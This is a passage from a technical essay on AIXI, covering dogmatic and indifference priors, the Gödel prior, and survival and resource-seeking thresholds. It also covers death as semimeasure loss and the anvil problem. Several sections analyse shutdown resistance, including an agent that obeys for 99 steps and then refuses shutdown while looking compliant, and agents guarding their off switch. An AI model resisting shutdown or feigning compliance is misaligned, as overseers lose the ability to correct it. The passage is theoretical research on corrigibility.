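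Theorem 7 requires the imposed policy to be computable, but this is a mild restriction. AIXI is not computable, so the theorem can't make AIXI with one prior copy AIXI with another forever. A program with a long enough lookup table can still copy it for any finite number of steps. A dogmatic prior can make the agent do nothing, work hard at some task, or press an off switch, and in each case the agent is still only maximising expected reward.

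Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents the dogmatic prior as a notable counterexample. Leike reports that Laurent Orseau had already disproved the conjecture by proving that AIXI falls short in some environment whichever universal prior it uses. Leike and Hutter's theorem adds that whoever chooses the prior can also choose the policy, and therefore how the agent falls short.

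### A prior under which every action is equally good

For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", a single mixture under which every policy is optimal (Theorem 6). The agent's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Corollary 9, by contrast, needs a different mixture for each policy.

The construction changes the reference machine. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent lives for m steps. The new machine reads m extra bits before each program, one for each step. If the bit for a given step is 1, the machine feeds the program the opposite of the action the agent took. Every program now comes in 2^m versions of equal weight, one for each possible string of extra bits. Averaged over these versions, the agent's actions make no difference to what it expects to observe.

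With a one-step lifetime, each program has just two versions, one with the actions unchanged and one with them swapped. If the original mixture gave an expected reward of 0.9 for one button and 0.1 for the other, the new mixture gives 0.5 for both. The off-switch agent in the previous section would also expect equal rewards from both actions if it thought the labels were as likely to be swapped as correct.

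Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The machine also has to match the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions can make a difference and the theorem no longer holds.

### The version in Leike's thesis

In his 2016 thesis, Leike proves the dogmatic-prior theorem with a different construction. The 2015 proof uses a single environment that copies the whole mixture ξ, so it works only if the agent's class contains such an environment. Many classes don't contain one. For example, the average of two mazes with walls in different places is usually not a maze.

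Leike instead gives every environment in the class its own hell copy, which behaves like the original while the agent follows π and pays zero forever after a departure. Let ρ be the mixture of these copies, each with the weight that its original had in ξ. The new mixture is

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ

An environment and its hell copy give the same probability to everything that happens along π, so experience changes both their weights by the same factor. The agent can learn which pair of environments fits its world, but not which member of the pair it is in. The hell copies' total share therefore stays at exactly 1 − ε, or 99 per cent when ε = 0.01. Departing from π is then worth at most ε, and the rest of the argument is the same as before. The weights add up to exactly 1, whereas the 2015 mixture leaves some weight unused. Leike states the theorem for deterministic policies, which name a single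 action after each history, because his thesis also covers policies that choose at random.

The thesis adds a third bad prior, which involves no threat of hell and is aimed at AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl searches for programs with a formal proof that they do not overestimate the reward they will earn, and it follows the one with the highest estimate. Leike alters the reference machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and outputs an impossibly high estimate if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves normally. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any program and never takes an action. Leike names this the Gödel prior, after Kurt Gödel's proof that such unprovable statements exist.

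### Where the threat fails

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI can still succeed at predicting bits if it always looks just one step ahead, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it."

A short horizon is not enough by itself to make an agent depart from π, though, because the environment ν withholds reward at the same step as the departure. The one-step agent departs because some of π's guesses are wrong. Once it has learned the pattern, it expects almost no reward from the next wrong guess, so v falls below the threshold and it tries the other bit. That bit is correct, and the reward of 1 refutes ν. An agent with a long horizon can also see that the next guess will fail, but it expects a third of all later guesses to succeed and won't risk losing those rewards. If π earned a moderate reward at every step, the one-step agent would keep following it too.

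The other exception is an agent that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if, roughly, the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's result that the value of such an agent's policy converges to the best possible value if its effective horizon grows without limit. The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that contain all but a small, fixed share of the remaining discount weight.

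The agent's horizon doesn't grow under geometric discounting, but it does if step t has weight 1/t². To cover 95 per cent of the remaining weight, the agent must then look ahead about 19 times its current age, or roughly 190 steps at step 10 and 19,000 at step 1,000. As Leike explains, exploring a finite ergodic process to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps make up a shrinking share of the remaining weight, so the reward lost by exploring eventually becomes negligible.

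This argument needs both conditions. Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can lock in a Bayesian agent whose effective horizon stays bounded, even when every environment it considers is ergodic. Such a class rules out permanent punishment, but a long enough punishment works nearly as well. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that expects 44 steps without reward before it can recover expects to lose 99 per cent of its possible discounted reward.

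The exception also depends on which environments the agent considers, not on which one it is in. AIXI may be in a world where every mistake is reversible, but the class of environments it considers still contains hells, and a dogmatic prior can give them most of the weight. Leike and Hutter add that any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, is vulnerable if it mixes over environments that respond to its actions and whoever sets its prior can reweight those environments at will.

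### A dogmatic agent in a simulated maze

Aslanides (2017) ran a small version of such an agent in *AIXIjs*, a program that simulates approximations of AIXI and related agents, mostly in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent starts in a corner. One square has a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, and walking or waiting elsewhere gives a reward of -1 per step. The agents typically plan six steps ahead using 600 randomly sampled futures, and a typical run lasts 200 steps.

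In the dogmatic run, Aslanides gave the agent a high probability, though less than 1, that the squares next to it were traps. It believed that a trap would give it a reward of −5 per step forever. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run, receiving a reward of −1 per step.

The payoffs show roughly how strong the belief had to be. At best, the neighbouring square would be the dispenser itself, worth 75 per step on average. If the agent thinks the probability of a trap is 95 per cent, moving there is worth 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 75 = −1 per step, the same as waiting. At any higher probability, it stays put even in this best case.

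This prior is simpler than the one in Theorem 7, because the agent avoids particular squares instead of any departure from a policy and considers a limited set of mazes instead of all computable environments. The agent still gets stuck in the same way, since waiting in the corner produces no evidence about the surrounding squares. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used the same software with priors that favoured no location for the dispenser. Their Bayesian agent kept moving through the maze until it found the dispenser, because each square it ruled out made the unvisited ones more likely to contain it.

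## What a dogmatic prior does to survival and resource seeking

Aslanides's agent stayed in its corner and never reached the dispenser, so a strong enough belief in traps can suppress resource seeking. How strong the belief must be depends on how much the agent expects to gain by departing from its policy.

### The weight a threat needs

Let p be the weight the agent gives to "hell follows if I depart from π", with the remaining 1 − p on the ordinary mixture ξ. Let V be the value of following π, which is the same with or without the threat, and V′ the value of the best departure if there is no hell. Following π is worth V and departing is worth (1 − p)V′. Following is therefore at least as good whenever

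p ≥ 1 − V/V′

In Leike and Hutter's construction, p is 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.99 when ε is 0.01. The formula also gives the threshold in the earlier off-switch example, 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78.

Leike and Hutter do not apply their theorem to survival or resources. The table does so for three invented cases.

| Policy π | V | V′ | Smallest p that secures π | Odds of hell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone resources that would help a lot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 4 to 5 |
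| Leave alone resources that would help slightly | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1 to 89 |
| Accept shutdown after one last full reward | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 89 to 1 |

An agent that already does well has little to gain from more resources, so it will avoid them if it assigns just over a 1 per cent chance to the belief that taking them leads to hell. Few people would call such an agent dogmatic, since a person who left a coin in a fountain because taking it had a 1-in-90 chance of ruining them would seem cautious.

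No value can exceed 1, however many resources the agent gains, so a weight of 1 − V on hell is always enough to keep it on π. For example, if π already earns half the possible reward, an agent that thinks departing from π is slightly more likely than not to lead to hell won't depart for any amount of resources.

The threat can also make the agent seek resources. Suppose π is to keep digging up ore the agent has no use for, which gives a reward of 0.3, while other work would give 0.9. If the agent puts a weight of 0.67 on hell, it will keep digging.

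Bostrom's thesis concerns intelligent agents, but one can exclude an agent that ignores useful resources as unintelligent only after choosing a prior by which to measure its intelligence. Legg-Hutter intelligence, the best-known formal measure, scores a policy by its average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under an ordinary prior, but also that doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal priors.

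### Why survival is harder to suppress

Threatening an agent works only if it has something to lose by disobeying. An agent about to accept shutdown has almost nothing to lose, because shutdown and hell both mean no reward from then on. In the table, accepting shutdown earns only one last reward of 1 more than hell, which is worth 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. Resisting is worth 0.9 if there is no hell, so the agent resists unless it thinks hell is at least 89 times as likely as no hell.

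The agent is harder to deter when it is more patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, the last reward is worth 0.1 and odds of 8 to 1 are enough to deter it. At a discount factor of 0.999, the last reward is worth only 0.001 and the odds have to reach 899 to 1.

A threat of this kind can make the agent accept shutdown only because no policy is worth exactly zero under ξ. If accepting were worth zero, departing would be better for any p below 1, because it would have a positive value. Accepting is worth more than zero because the mixture includes environments in which the off switch is fake and the agent keeps collecting reward after pressing it. Suppose the agent gives these environments a probability of one in a million, expects no last reward, and values continuing to run at 0.9. Accepting shutdown is then worth 0.0000009, and odds of a million to one on hell are enough to make the agent accept.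 Twenty bits of program length produce odds of that size.

Leike and Hutter's proof for a limited number of steps therefore covers shutdown too. If π shuts down at step 100, some ε is small enough for every history that leads there, but no single ε is guaranteed to work for infinitely many histories, because the value of shutdown can keep falling towards zero. For example, an agent that sees other robots' off switches work becomes steadily more confident that its own switch will too, so it takes a stronger threat to make the agent shut down.

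A threat too weak to make the agent accept shutdown can still make it obey for a long time. Suppose π earns the full reward at every step until a shutdown at step 100, the discount factor is 0.99, and the odds of hell are 10 to 1. Departing from π is worth 0.9/11, or about 0.082, at any step. At step 100 the last reward is worth only 0.01, so the agent refuses to shut down. At step 99, collecting one more reward before departing is worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.082, or about 0.091, so the agent does better to wait. It therefore obeys for 99 steps and then refuses, as it planned to from the start. During those 99 steps, an observer couldn't distinguish it from an agent that was going to accept shutdown.

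Self-preservation also includes guarding against a shutdown that might not happen. Elliott Thornley models this with an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, lower the chance that someone presses it, or press it itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem, which rests on six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning. Under these assumptions, the agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it predicts will happen without a press, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what it predicts will happen with one.

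In Thornley's model, the three actions change only the probability that the button gets pressed. Under a dogmatic prior for "leave the button alone", the agent also believes that preventing the pressing leads to hell, so it can leave the button alone even if it prefers running to being shut down.

This is much easier to secure than acceptance of a certain shutdown. Let g be the probability that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone. If running is worth 0.9, shutdown is worth 0.01, and prevention always works, the threshold is

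p ≥ 1 − [0.01g + 0.9(1 − g)]/0.9 ≈ 0.99g

Hell only has to be about as likely as shutdown for an agent to leave its shutdown button unguarded. For example, an agent that faces a 10 per cent chance of shutdown leaves the button unguarded if it assigns a 10 per cent probability to hell.

### Agents with different goals give in to the same threat

The threat works on agents with very different goals. In the off-switch example, each agent had a random utility between 0 and 1 for being off and for each of three projects. Suppose every agent assigns probability p to the ON button leading to a trap where every outcome is worth 0.

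An agent whose best project is worth m presses ON if being off is worth less to it than (1 − p)m. The utility of being off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability of this is (1 − p)m. The best of three random projects is worth 3/4 on average, which gives an overall survival rate of

(3/4) × (1 − p)

With no trap, 75 per cent of agents stay on. When p is 0.9, only 7.5 per cent do, and the rest shut themselves down. Adding options barely changes this, since even with 99 projects only 9.9 per cent stay on. These agents shut down more readily than AIXI because many of them value being off to some degree, whereas AIXI gets no reward once it is off. A shared prior can therefore make agents with different goals converge on shutdown, just as true beliefs made them converge on survival.

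### Drives as motives and drives as behaviour

The dogmatic agent's false beliefs change only the means it chooses, not its aim. It leaves the resources alone to avoid losing all future reward. Similarly, someone who refuses a medicine because they believe it is poison may want to live just as much as someone who takes it.

"Drive" can refer to the aim or to the behaviour. Bostrom, as quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), writes that agents would "care instrumentally to some degree about their own survival", which describes a motive. But his general thesis also includes the claim that agents are likely to pursue the things that help them, and a dogmatic prior can make that false. In Thorstad's terms, Goal Realization can hold for the dogmatic agent while Goal Pursuit fails, because the resources would help the agent but it doesn't seek them.

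An agent with true beliefs can also have a motive but act against it. Everitt and colleagues list goal preservation among the convergent goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future versions share them. They then describe an exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

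The dogmatic agent has no drive for resources, even as a means, because it expects taking them to bring almost no reward. It still desires reward, as AIXI does by definition, and is ready to do whatever it believes will secure it, so it would want the resources if it stopped believing in hell.

A critic could reply that a drive like this can't be used to predict behavior, since it is compatible with hoarding, passivity and shutting down on request. Tarsney treats convergence as a way to predict what agents will do when nobody knows their final goals, and he represents an agent's instrumental goals by what it is disposed to choose. By that standard, a motive that never affects any choice isn't an instrumental goal.

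Given its beliefs, though, the dogmatic agent's motive does affect its choices. If the expected reward from π falls far enough, the agent abandons π and maximises expected reward under ξ, whereas an agent that valued obedience for its own sake would stay. It also abandons π if someone forces it to depart once and a reward follows, because the reward rules out hell. From then on it gathers resources wherever an ordinary AIXI would. The threshold for abandoning π also lets us measure the strength of the drive by the weight on hell needed to hold it back.

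These are real predictions, but only someone who knows the agent's prior can make them. The critic is right about the original use of the argument, which was to predict an agent's behaviour while knowing very little about the agent. That behaviour is harder to predict without knowing the agent's prior than without knowing its goals.

### The same behaviour from odd beliefs or odd rewards

In the discussion of Armstrong's Heaven and Hell example, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out an ambiguity between an agent's prior and its utility function. Expected utility multiplies the two together, so some changes to both at once leave every choice the same. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives the example of an investor who buys bonds rather than stocks. Losing money might hurt him badly, or he might overestimate the chance of losing it, and we can't tell which from his purchases alone.

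The trade-off can be calculated exactly for the dogmatic agent. If ε is 0.01, the agent that could raise its value from 0.5 to 0.9 with more resources assigns probability 100/101 to hell.

| Prior | Rewards | Value of leaving the resources | Value of taking them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.9 | Take them |
| Dogmatic | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.009 | Leave them |
| Ordinary | Divided by 101 after any departure from π | 0.5 | 0.009 | Leave them |

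The agent with the dogmatic prior expects hell if it disobeys, while the agent with the reduced rewards expects no hell but hardly cares about anything it earns after disobeying. The two agents agree on the value of each policy, so they behave identically. If they are forced to disobey once, both then rank their options by ξ, the first because hell gives zero reward whatever it does, and the second because all its remaining rewards are reduced by the same factor. A change in rewards can also cancel the effect of the dogmatic prior. An agent with that prior would take the resources if its rewards after disobeying were multiplied by 101.

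Armstrong derives a more general exchange in *utility vs probability idea synthesis*. If an agent can't affect whether some event X happens, doubling the odds of X has the same effect on its choices as doubling all its utilities in the worlds where X happens. Let X be "the world punishes departures", and suppose the agent gives X a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. Taking the resources is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and leaving them is worth 0.5, so the agent takes them. Multiplying the odds by four makes them even and reduces the value of taking the resources to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the agent leaves them. Dividing its rewards by four in every world where X doesn't happen has the same effect, because taking the resources is then worth 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.18 and leaving them is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2.

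*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves an extreme version of this exchange. An agent that treats an event as impossible behaves like one that has true beliefs but gets a fixed reward whenever the event happens. In the paper's coin-toss example, someone certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will someone who knows the coin is fair but gets the same reward on heads however they bet. Here too, the agent must be unable to influence the event.

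Armstrong notes that which outcome counts as zero matters when the agent can influence the event. This affects the reduced-reward agent in the table, which chooses whether to depart from π. Adding 0.1 to every reward, including those in hell, would not change how an ordinary AIXI behaves. But if the reduced-reward agent's increased rewards were still divided by 101 after a departure, it would keep following π even when π yielded only 0.1, the reward available in hell. For it to keep matching the dogmatic agent, its rewards after a departure would have to shrink towards 0.1 instead of zero.

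Changing an agent's beliefs can't always have the same effect as changing its utility function. According to a reply to Armstrong's post, if two utility functions favour different actions in the same world, changing that world's weight can't make one agent act like the other unless the weight becomes zero. For instance, if taking the resources is best in every world an agent considers, no reweighting of those worlds will stop the agent from taking them. The reply suggests getting around this by using worlds that the agent can't tell apart from its observations. Leike and Hutter's hell environment is such a world, and AIXI's class already contains it, so changing the weights is enough to change how AIXI acts.

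Behaviour alone therefore can't show that the dogmatic agent keeps its original motive. We can say this of AIXI because its definition specifies the prior and the rewards separately. From behaviour alone, we could equally well describe an agent as having ordinary beliefs and little interest in rewards earned through disobedience. If someone then replaced the agent's prior with an ordinary one, an agent that had feared hell would take the resources, but one that had little interest in those rewards would still leave them.

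## Why an agent's beliefs about its own death depend on its prior

An agent has a reason to resist shutdown only if it expects shutdown to leave it worse off. AIXI cannot learn whether it would from its own past, because it has never died, and an agent that does die cannot use the experience. Its expectations about its own death must come from its prior, or from evidence about other events that is relevant under that prior. Similarly, the dogmatic agent's fear of hell lasts because the agent never tests it.

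### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that AIXI's mathematics already has room for death. Some of the programs AIXI considers reach a point after which they never produce another percept, which is an observation together with its reward. No algorithm can find all these programs and remove them, so the class has to include them. In environments of this kind, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. The gap is the semimeasure loss:

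L = 1 − (total probability of all possible next percepts)

Suppose only two percepts are possible, and an environment gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. L is the remaining 0.1, which Martin and colleagues interpret as a 10 per cent chance that the agent dies, because a policy picks an action only in response to a percept, and an agent that receives no percept never acts again. This definition can represent any sequence of death probabilities, since there is always an environment whose losses match it.

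One could instead model death as a state in which the agent receives the same percept forever. Theorem 5 of the paper proves that the two definitions are equivalent for a reward-maximising agent if the reward in the death state is zero. The proof takes an environment with some loss and adds a "death percept" that has the missing probability and repeats forever once it occurs. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards weighted by probability and discount. All the new terms in this sum contain the death reward, which is zero, so every policy has the same value as before. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of zero, although nobody specified that number, and it needs no concept of death to do so.

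Leike and Hutter's hell also gives zero reward forever, so their theorem would work just as well if that environment instead stopped producing percepts once the agent departed from the policy π. An agent with this modified prior believes that disobeying π will kill it, so it obeys out of ordinary self-preservation, based on a false belief. This belief is slightly easier to refute than a belief in hell. If someone forces the agent to disobey, any percept shows that it was wrong about dying, whereas a blank observation with no reward is what an agent that believed in hell would expect.

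### How a shift in rewards reverses the drive

To separate the effect of rewards from the effect of beliefs, Martin and colleagues first consider AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment μ from the start. They assume it always has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately (Theorem 7), because that action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative and an immediately fatal action is available, AIμ takes one (Theorem 8), because 0 is better than anything it could get by living.

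Normally, adding the same amount to every reward has no effect on an agent's choices. But suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step while it runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can also end its life. Dying is worth 0, so it keeps running. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that the scale goes from −1 to 0, running is worth −0.4 per step and dying is still worth 0, so the agent ends its life. Its choice changes because the subtraction doesn't apply to the implicit reward for death. If the designers had included an explicit death state and shifted its reward as well, dying would be worth −1 and the agent would keep running.

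Subtracting anything more than 0.6 has the same effect. Subtracting 0.5 makes the agent protect itself when it expects a reward of 0.6 per step on the old scale (0.1 on the new one) and seek death when it expects 0.4 (−0.1 on the new one).

Martin and colleagues suggest using the reward range as a safety control. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of making itself more intelligent. They call the proposal tentative, since a suicidal agent is also dangerous and would need a safe way to destroy itself.

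AIμ has true beliefs, so its prior plays no part in this reversal. The convergence argument assumes that survival helps with most final goals, and whether it helps AIμ depends on where the designers put zero on the reward scale. AIXI has to estimate the chance of death from its mixture ξ, so the prior matters as well. For example, under a dogmatic prior where disobeying the policy π leads to death, AIXI disobeys at once if all rewards are negative, because it prefers death to following π.

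### Death or ignorance

The mathematics does not require interpreting missing probability, called semimeasure loss, as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops producing percepts may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions.

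On this alternative reading, the missing probability belongs to some continuation of the history, but the agent doesn't know which. Each way of sharing out the missing probability gives a different distribution compatible with the agent's beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it gives the lowest expected utility that any of those distributions allows. A third option is to normalise the remaining probabilities, rescaling them so that they add up to 1.

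An example shows how the three readings affect the drive to survive. A safe option gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. A risky option has a loss of one half at the first step and no loss after that, and it otherwise gives a reward of 0.8 at every step. On the scale from 0 to 1, the safe option is worth 0.6. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes it worth −0.4.

| Reading of the missing probability | Risky option, rewards 0 to 1 | Choice | Risky option, rewards −1 to 0 | Choice |
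|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.4 | Safe | −0.1 | Risky |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0.4 | Safe | −0.6 | Safe |
| Normalised | 0.8 | Risky | −0.2 | Risky |

The first two readings agree on the original scale. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they always agree when rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward, because the worst possible future then gives zero reward, as death does. The two readings differ when rewards are negative. The pessimistic agent assigns the gap the worst available reward, which shifts along with all the others, so its choice doesn't change. An agent that normalises ignores the gap on either scale and has no drive to avoid it.

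Pessimism doesn't always make the agent more careful. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the first action pays 1 per step. The second pays 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before it pays. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking the second action is worth 2/3 and always taking the first is worth 1. But 1 is the lowest reward in this environment, so a pessimist assumes it will keep receiving at least 1 per step even if the interaction ends. It values always taking the second action at 4/3, so it chooses that action.

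The pessimistic reading has a technical advantage. Under fairly mild conditions, a program can approximate its values from below, but this isn't always possible for the death reading with negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. In the table's example, an optimist who filled the gap with full reward would value the risky option at 0.9 and seek it out. An agent with a fixed prior and fixed rewards can therefore avoid the gap, ignore it or pursue it, depending on how its designers interpret the missing probability.

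Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to utilities other than reward. Designers who choose the death reading must then assign a utility to every finite history, which means deciding how good each possible completed life would be. This makes the value of dying an explicit choice instead of a side effect of the reward scale.

### Why surviving danger makes AIXI more confident

On the death reading with non-negative rewards, AIXI avoids an action if it believes the action is likely enough to kill it. Experience can only weaken that belief. For any risky environment, Martin and colleagues define a safe twin by normalising the probabilities, so 0.7 and 0.2 in the earlier example become about 0.78 and 0.22. In the twin, death has zero probability, but the chance of each observation is the same as it is for a survivor in the risky environment.

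Each time the agent survives a step with loss L, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the risky environment against its twin by 1 − L. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and a dead agent can't update, so the odds never rise (Theorem 10). Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI only sees histories in which it has stayed alive.

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in an environment with a 10 per cent risk of death at every step rather than in a safe one. After surviving 66 steps, it considers the two about equally likely. This reasoning is correct, even though only about one agent in a thousand survives that long in the risky environment. If the starting odds reflect how common the two environments are, about half of all survivors are in the safe one. But a survivor in the risky environment underestimates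 its risk, and AIμ, which knows the risk, would behave more cautiously.

Whether an agent risks death can depend on its prior. For example, suppose an agent can receive a reward of 0.5 per step by staying at home or 0.6 per step by crossing a bridge. The bridge is either harmless or has a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent at each crossing, before it collects the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, crossing forever gives a discounted average of 0.6 per step if the bridge is harmless and about 0.28 if it is deadly. The agent will cross if it assigns a probability below about 0.32 to the bridge being deadly.

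An agent that starts at 0.30 therefore crosses. If it survives ten crossings, its estimate falls to 0.13, and it keeps crossing. An agent that starts at 0.35 stays at home forever and never revises its estimate. The two agents have the same goal and live in the same world, so the small difference in their starting beliefs determines whether they keep risking their lives.

Martin and colleagues also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death at the next step falls to zero in the limit, whatever actions it takes (Theorem 11). This limit applies to an agent that keeps surviving. But an agent facing a constant 10 per cent risk of death at each step has no chance of living forever, so the growth of its confidence while it survives matters more than the limit.

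Theorem 11 is the only result restricted to the Solomonoff prior, which gives each environment the weight 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The others hold for any Bayesian mixture over a suitable class, and Theorem 10 requires the class to contain the safe twin. The proof of Theorem 11 uses the Solomonoff weights to bound the total expected squared difference between AIXI's predictions and the twin's by ln 2 times the twin's complexity. The same argument seems to give a bound of ln(1/w) for any prior that assigns the twin a positive weight w. If so, a dogmatic prior doesn't stop the agent from growing confident. With ε = 0.01, the reduced weights add at most ln 200, or about 5.3, to the bound.

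### The cliff that AIXI never tries

This growing confidence covers only what the agent actually does. In an example from Martin and colleagues, AIXI can take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff and certainly die, and it keeps taking the safe action. They write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." An environment where the jump is fatal and one where it is safe predict the same percepts as long as AIXI doesn't jump, so its experience never changes their relative odds.

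Whether AIXI jumps off a cliff depends on its prior, so we can't assume that it will stay. It stays if the probability it gives to the cliff being deadly is at least 1 − V/V′, where V is the value of staying and V′ is the value of jumping if the cliff is harmless. This threshold has the same form as the one that keeps a dogmatic agent following its policy. An agent above the threshold stays and never finds out whether it was right. An agent below it jumps and immediately learns if the cliff is harmless, but learns nothing if the cliff is deadly.

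So AIXI never confirms by direct experience that an action is certain to kill it. If it avoids the action, it gets no evidence, and if it takes the action and survives, the belief was false. In this respect, the fear of death is like the fear of hell. But an ordinary prior can connect the cliff with things the agent sees, such as other robots falling and breaking, whereas nothing it sees while following π is evidence about the hell. The anvil problem is largely a dispute about whether AIXI can apply such evidence to itself.

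### The anvil problem

In a 2008 comment quoted in Fox's *Anvil Problem*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happened. He said AIXI can't conceive of an outside event that changes its own computations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) supports part of this, describing AIXI's policy as fixed, with nothing in the environment able to overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player.

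In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) adds an argument based on the prior's preference for simple programs. He argues that for any program that produces all the inputs so far and then stops, some simpler program produces the same inputs and carries on. An agent that has never lost its body therefore has no reason to expect its inputs to end when an anvil lands on it. He compares the agent to someone who has been burned and cut in several toaster accidents, who will expect more injuries but won't conclude that the next slice of toast will end the universe.

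AIXI can represent its own destruction, despite the charge that it cannot, if destruction means the end of its percepts. Its hypothesis class includes programs that stop, and Martin and colleagues' definition of death depends on them. Bensinger's argument is better read as a claim about how much weight the prior gives these programs. That weight depends on the reference machine, because shorter programs get more weight and "stop when the anvil lands" is a short program on some machines.

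Even a small prior weight on death can keep an agent from being indifferent to it. If stopping takes ten extra bits, the agent thinks death is about a thousandth as likely as carrying on. If its life is worth 0.9, the cliff formula implies that it will leave the anvil alone unless it expects a harmless impact to raise that value by more than about 0.0009. An agent with this prior would therefore still risk its life for small gains.

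One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on Bensinger's criticisms replied that receiving no more observations is not really different from receiving a fixed "black" observation with a fixed reward, and that AIXI considers every computable possibility of the second kind. The researcher granted that AIXI may not know the anvil is dangerous before dropping it, but said this is true of any learning agent, including a human, and has nothing to do with whether the agent understands its own algorithm. The researcher added that teachers could use low rewards to keep AIXI away from danger while it learns, much as parents do with children.

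Bensinger doubts that such training would be enough. AIXI would learn to avoid what its teachers consider dangerous, so it might not fear an exotic threat they had overlooked. It might accept a brief punishment if it suspected a large reward lay at the bottom of the cliff. It might also notice that the punishments stopped whenever nobody was near the button.

Bensinger also considers a more extreme remedy, in which the designers give AIXI terrible simulated experiences before connecting it to its body. AIXI might then expect those experiences to return if its body is destroyed, and so protect itself. He objects that this false belief could spread and make the agent afraid of harmless things. If it didn't spread, the agent's tests might eventually lead it to give up the belief. By contrast, he argues, an agent with reasonable beliefs about its place in the world would acquire a fear of death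 for the instrumental reasons Omohundro described. The convergence argument therefore assumes that the agent has such beliefs.

Bensinger says that people have never experienced their own deaths either, but they can watch others die and conclude that the same could happen to them. AIXI can't reason in quite this way because it isn't computable, so no environment in its class contains an exact copy of it.

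Fox mentions that AIXI could be patched by redefining what it does after actions it would not have chosen. Ordinary AIXI assumes that it chose every action in its record. If engineers tamper with its hardware and its arm moves the wrong way, it treats the movement as its own odd choice and learns nothing about its vulnerability. The redefined agent instead works out what it would have chosen at each earlier step and compares this with what it sees its body doing. If the two differ whenever someone interferes with its circuits, it learns that physical events can come between its choices and their effects.

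Suppose the engineers do this many times without causing lasting harm. The simplest explanation is that the agent's movements depend on the state of its hardware, which also implies that an anvil would disrupt them permanently. The agent can reach this conclusion without believing that its decisions are computed inside the machine. When something computable interferes with its actions, this agent provably does as well as ordinary AIXI would in a world whose rules include the interference. That result is exact, but the step from small disturbances to the anvil is an informal argument that relies on the prior favouring one simple physical law.

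A dogmatic prior can block that step. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent weight to an environment that copies the ordinary mixture ξ until an anvil lands on the agent, then gives full reward forever. Dropping the anvil then has a value of at least 0.99. No amount of tampering beforehand gives evidence against the belief, because the environment matches ξ until the anvil lands. The agent therefore drops the anvil at once unless it expects nearly full reward without doing so.

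### When the environment can rewrite the agent

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that lack AIXI's protection from the outside world. The agent's code is stored in the environment, which can read and change it, and a separate, infinitely fast machine runs whatever code is there. An agent in this model can die by having its code changed into something that no longer pursues its goal.

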